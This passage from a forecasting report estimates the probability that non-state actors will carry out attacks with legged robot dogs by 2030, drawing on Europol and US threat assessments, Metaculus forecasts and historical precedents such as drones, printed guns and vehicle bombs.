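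The experts were most worried about fraud, the spread of extremism, and harassment or stalking. They did not rank physical attacks among the highest-risk threats. Their favourite countermeasures included registering robots or giving them identity markers. Both exercises suggest that experts expect criminals to use robots to gather information or communicate with people sooner than to carry payloads.

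### What officials expect now

In December 2025 Europol's Innovation Lab published *The Unmanned Future(s)*, a study of drones, robots and crime. Van der Hoeven's *Europol Warns* explains that the study describes plausible scenarios, not predictions. The scenarios set in 2035 include drone swarms and greater use of drones by organised crime, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats*. These scenarios can help police plan, but the study does not assign them probabilities.

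Europol's account of past criminal drone use is more useful for forecasting. Europol dates this use to around 2010 and calls the period since then a "15-year learning process", according to the Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech*. According to eucrim, Europol regards 2022 as a turning point, when organised crime began using unmanned systems in every domain. If criminals also took about 12 years to reach that point with robot dogs, starting from the Go2's launch in 2023, they would reach it around 2035.

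Europol's annual terrorism report uses data from national governments, which reported 45 attacks in the EU in 2025, including those that failed or that police stopped.

| Method | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Stabbing | 15 |
| Bombing | 11 |
| Arson | 7 |
| Shooting | 5 |
| Damage to property | 2 |
| Vehicle ramming | 1 |
| Not specified | 4 |

The list has no category for drones or robots, although a government could have reported an attack with one under another heading, such as bombing. Lone attackers carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, and nine of those 12 used a blade. Most of these attackers could probably have afforded a cheap drone.

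Europol also reports that extremists are interested in drones and 3D-printed weapons, and that drones appeared regularly in their propaganda in 2025. It thinks modern technology is making sophisticated attacks easier even for individuals.

American officials have similar expectations. Gabbard (2026), the US director of national intelligence, told senators in March that Islamist groups had lost some of their ability to carry out large, complex attacks and had turned to spreading propaganda and encouraging individuals in the West. The 2026 US threat assessment lists lone attackers as the most likely terrorist threat at home, according to Fox News' *Lone wolf attackers pose most likely terror threat* (2026). Such assessments can draw on secret intelligence, but outsiders can't check how the agencies weighed it.

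Mexican cartels show that having a weapon is a poor guide to where a group will use it. According to WaterISAC's *First Responders Toolbox*, the American counterterrorism agencies, FBI and local officials behind JCAT's joint assessment, *Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems by FTO-Designated Mexico-Based Cartels* (2025), knew of no cartel drone attack inside the United States. They thought the cartels would probably avoid one because it would attract police attention and endanger their business. American military action against the cartels could change that. The cartels already use drones for surveillance, smuggling and armed attacks (NCITE, 2026). They can afford drones on either side of the border, so price doesn't explain the lack of known attacks in the United States.

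### Open forecasting questions

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates for future events. Its users have forecast several related events, but the site does not seem to have a question about a non-state actor using a legged robot.

The closest forecast concerns governments. In *Questions by exmateriae*, the Metaculus user exmateriae asks whether any state force will deploy at least 5,000 quadrupeds in an active conflict zone before 2031. In early December 2026, 85 forecasters put the chance at 50 percent. It had been 40 percent in mid-2026, based on 46 forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Will any national military or state-affiliated armed forces deploy at least 5,000*. The arguments for include rapid growth in production, and those against include the robots' trouble with mud. Fifty-three forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that Russia or Ukraine would deploy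 a million ground robots in a single year before 2031.

Forecasters have become more confident that capable robots will be cheap. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* gave a 74 percent chance that a robot meeting this description would learn new tasks from video and cost less than $20,000. The forecast was 48 percent in September 2025, according to a list of related questions on Metaculus' *Will China be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024).

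The forecasts about violence cover a wider range of machines. In *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict*, Wombat asked whether autonomous weapons would do this by 2035. In late 2024, 53 people put the probability at 68 percent, which is high for an event that requires both autonomy and at least 50 deaths. At about the same time, forecasters put the probability that a terrorist drone attack would injure or kill someone in the United States before 2026 at 20 percent.

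On Metaculus' *Will an aerial drone terrorist attack result in an injury or death* (2024), the forecast for that attack had fallen to 7 percent by October 2025. Much of the fall came from the approaching deadline, but if the monthly risk had stayed the same, the forecast should have dropped further, to between 3 and 5 percent. The forecasters apparently thought the monthly risk had risen.

In May 2026, about 10 traders on Manifold, a similar site where people bet play money, gave *Humanoid robot kills human in Ukrain war in 2026?* a 6 percent chance. With so few traders, a single one could have moved the estimate a long way.

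### From the drone lag to an estimate for 2030

The event to estimate is the first independently confirmed attack by a non-state actor using a legged robot, between 5 December 2026 and the end of 2030. This includes failed attacks but not plots that police stop beforehand.

Suppose such attacks would occur at an average rate of λ per year. The chance of at least one within T years is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

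Here T is 4.07 years. The fastest drone users attacked about two years after capable drones became cheap, which suggests a starting rate of 0.5 per year. Five multipliers, all of them judgements, then adjust this rate for the ways robot dogs differ from those drones.

| Step | Value | Range | Chance by end of 2030 after this step | Final chance if only this value varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone rate | 0.5 a year | 0.25 to 1 | 87% | 12% to 41% |
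| Price | × 0.8 | 0.65 to 1 | 80% | 19% to 28% |
| Usefulness compared with a drone | × 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.5 | 28% | 10% to 49% |
| AI reliability | × 1.3 | 1 to 1.7 | 35% | 19% to 29% |
| Robots in circulation | × 0.7 | 0.5 to 1 | 26% | 17% to 32% |
| Controls | × 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 23% | 21% to 26% |

The price multiplier is close to 1 because a Go2 costs about as much as a good camera drone, but slightly below 1 because robots that reliably climb ordinary stairs still cost far more.

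Usefulness has the lowest multiplier. Drones are better for most outdoor attacks, so the estimate assumes that attackers would want to use robot dogs only a fifth as often as drones. Some of those attackers might want a robot for the publicity even if a drone would work better.

More reliable AI raises the rate only slightly, because an attacker can steer a robot by hand. Language models already make robots easier to program, and they will probably improve by 2030.

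The number of robots in circulation matters because people need to come across a machine before they think of misusing it. One Metaculus estimate puts the number of quadrupeds built so far at about 80,000, doubling every 10 months. Brundage and colleagues say Americans registered 670,000 drones in 2016 and 2017. At the estimated growth rate, the quadruped total would not pass that number until early 2029.

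The total would be about 3.4 million by the end of 2030, but a shortage of parts could slow the growth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* suggests that quadruped output could double every five to eight months if it grew like the most comparable products. However, the supply of precision gears currently limits output to about 750,000 a year. If that limit remained, the total in 2030 would be closer to 2 million.

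Controls reduce the rate by only a tenth. Unitree's large market share gives governments some influence, but similar influence over DJI did little to stop armed groups from using its drones.

Multiplying the estimates gives a rate of 0.066 a year, which implies a 23 percent chance by the end of 2030. If each range in the table has an 80 percent chance of containing the right value, and the errors are independent, the 80 percent range for that chance is about 7 to 61 percent. The errors are probably related, since a more useful robot would also sell in larger numbers, so the true range may be wider.

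The adjusted rate fits the past better than the drone rate. At the drone rate of 0.5 attacks a year, the chance of no attacks in the 3.4 years since the Go2's launch would be 18 percent. At the adjusted rate it would be 80 percent. This is a weak test, because the lack of attacks so far was one reason for choosing such a low multiplier for usefulness.

### A cheaper robot or a more reliable one

Halving the price of a basic Go2, to about $700, might raise the price multiplier from 0.8 to 0.9. The chance of an attack by the end of 2030 would then be 26 percent instead of 23. Even if price no longer mattered, the chance would be only 28 percent.

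A large gain in autonomous reliability would have a bigger effect. If robot dogs could navigate unfamiliar buildings without supervision and the reliability multiplier rose from 1.3 to 2, the chance would be 34 percent. Such robots would probably also be more useful relative to drones, because one person could send them into places where drones work badly. If the usefulness multiplier also rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the chance would be 46 percent.

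Both comparisons assume that the change happens immediately. If the gain in reliability came at the end of 2028, the chance would be about 35 percent. Drones might also become more reliable indoors, which would give robot dogs less of an advantage.

A price cut would raise the chance more if the robot were also more capable. If the price of a robot that could climb ordinary stairs and carry 20 kg fell to $3,000, usefulness might rise to 0.3 and the price multiplier to 0.9. Those values give a 36 percent chance, with no more improvement in AI than in the main estimate.

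### Why drones may be the wrong precedent

Drones gave armed groups their first cheap way to see and attack from the air. Robot dogs offer no comparable advantage, because people, cars and motorbikes already travel on the ground. The two-year lag also comes from the quickest adopter, the Islamic State, whereas JNIM took ten years.

Three other technologies make useful comparisons:

- **3D-printed guns:** The first design for a mostly printed gun became public in 2013. In 2019 a man attacked people in Halle, Germany, with homemade weapons that included printed parts. As with robot dogs, most attackers had a better alternative, in this case an ordinary gun. Printed guns appeal mainly where ordinary ones are hard to get, and some of Myanmar's resistance groups used them early in the war for that reason.
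- **Vehicle bombs:** Ford began selling the Model T in 1908. One of the first attacks with a motor vehicle carrying explosives took place in Bath, Michigan, in 1927, and such attacks became common only decades later. Attackers did not always need a car, since the bombers of Wall Street in 1920 used a horse-drawn wagon.
- **Household robots:** Cheap robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale since 2002, and Brundage and colleagues put sales of personal and domestic robots at 5.4 million in 2015 alone. No attack with one is publicly known. They are also too small to be of much use to an attacker, so this comparison is probably too reassuring.

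The next table converts each lag to a yearly rate. There has been no known attack using household robots in 24 years, so the calculation uses half an attack, a common way to avoid a rate of zero.

| Precedent | Time to first known attack | Chance for robot dogs by end of 2030 | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial drones | 2 years | 87% | 23% |
| 3D-printed guns | 6 years | 49% | 29% |
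| Vehicle bombs | 19 years | 19% | 10% |
| Household robots | None in 24 years | 8% | 8% |

The adjusted figures for printed guns and vehicle bombs assume half the original rate, because both met a clearer need than robot dogs do. Weighting drones at 40 percent, printed guns at 25 percent, vehicle bombs at 20 percent and household robots at 15 percent gives an overall estimate of 20 percent. Equal weights would give 18 percent, so the exact weights make little difference.

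The estimate is biased upwards because it draws on drones, printed guns and vehicle bombs, all of which attackers did eventually use. People have feared some other weapons for decades without seeing many attacks. The Combating Terrorism Center published an article on what can be learned from the history of hype about terrorists using weapons of mass destruction. Robot dogs are far easier to get than those weapons, so the comparison is loose, but a frightening scenario may still attract more attention than its likelihood warrants.

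### Repeated attacks and wider spread

Repeated use of robot dogs here means at least 10 confirmed attacks by the same group within a year. The Islamic State and JNIM each took about two years from their first drone attack to reach 30 a year, so a group using robot dogs might need about 18 months from its first attack to reach 10.

The first attack would therefore have to come by about mid-2029. If the chance of a first attack by the end of 2030 is 20 percent, the chance of one by mid-2029 is 13 percent. Many groups in the drone record attacked only once or twice, so the chance that a group would keep attacking is perhaps 30 percent. Multiplying the two gives about a 4 percent chance that a group attacks by mid-2029 and then keeps attacking.

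Price matters more for repeated attacks than for a first one, because attackers have to replace the robots they lose. Reliability would matter more too, since a robot that fails half the time is much less attractive to a group planning a series of attacks than to someone who wants one dramatic video.

"Dozens of groups" here means at least 24, each with at least one confirmed attack. If robot dogs followed the same timetable as drones, about 23 groups would have attacked with them by the end of 2030, seven and a half years after the Go2's launch. But robot dogs are already behind that timetable, because the fastest groups had attacked with drones by this stage and no group is known to have attacked with a robot dog. To reach the threshold by the end of 2030, 24 groups would have to carry out their first attacks within four years.

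That would probably require a first attack by the end of 2027, which has about a 6 percent chance. Robot dogs would then have to spread faster than drones did, which has perhaps a 5 percent chance because they are less useful than drones to most groups. The chance of both is about 0.3 percent.

| Event by the end of 2030 | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed attack by a non-state actor | 20% | 6% to 54% |
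| At least 10 confirmed attacks by one group within a year | 4% | 1% to 16% |
| Confirmed attacks by at least 24 groups | 0.3% | under 0.1% to 2% |

Large deployments by governments would raise all three estimates, because opponents could capture some of the robots and watch footage of the others. Metaculus users think it is about as likely as not that an army will send 5,000 quadrupeds to a war. None of the estimates covers smuggling or scouting, which could come earlier than an attack but are much easier to miss.
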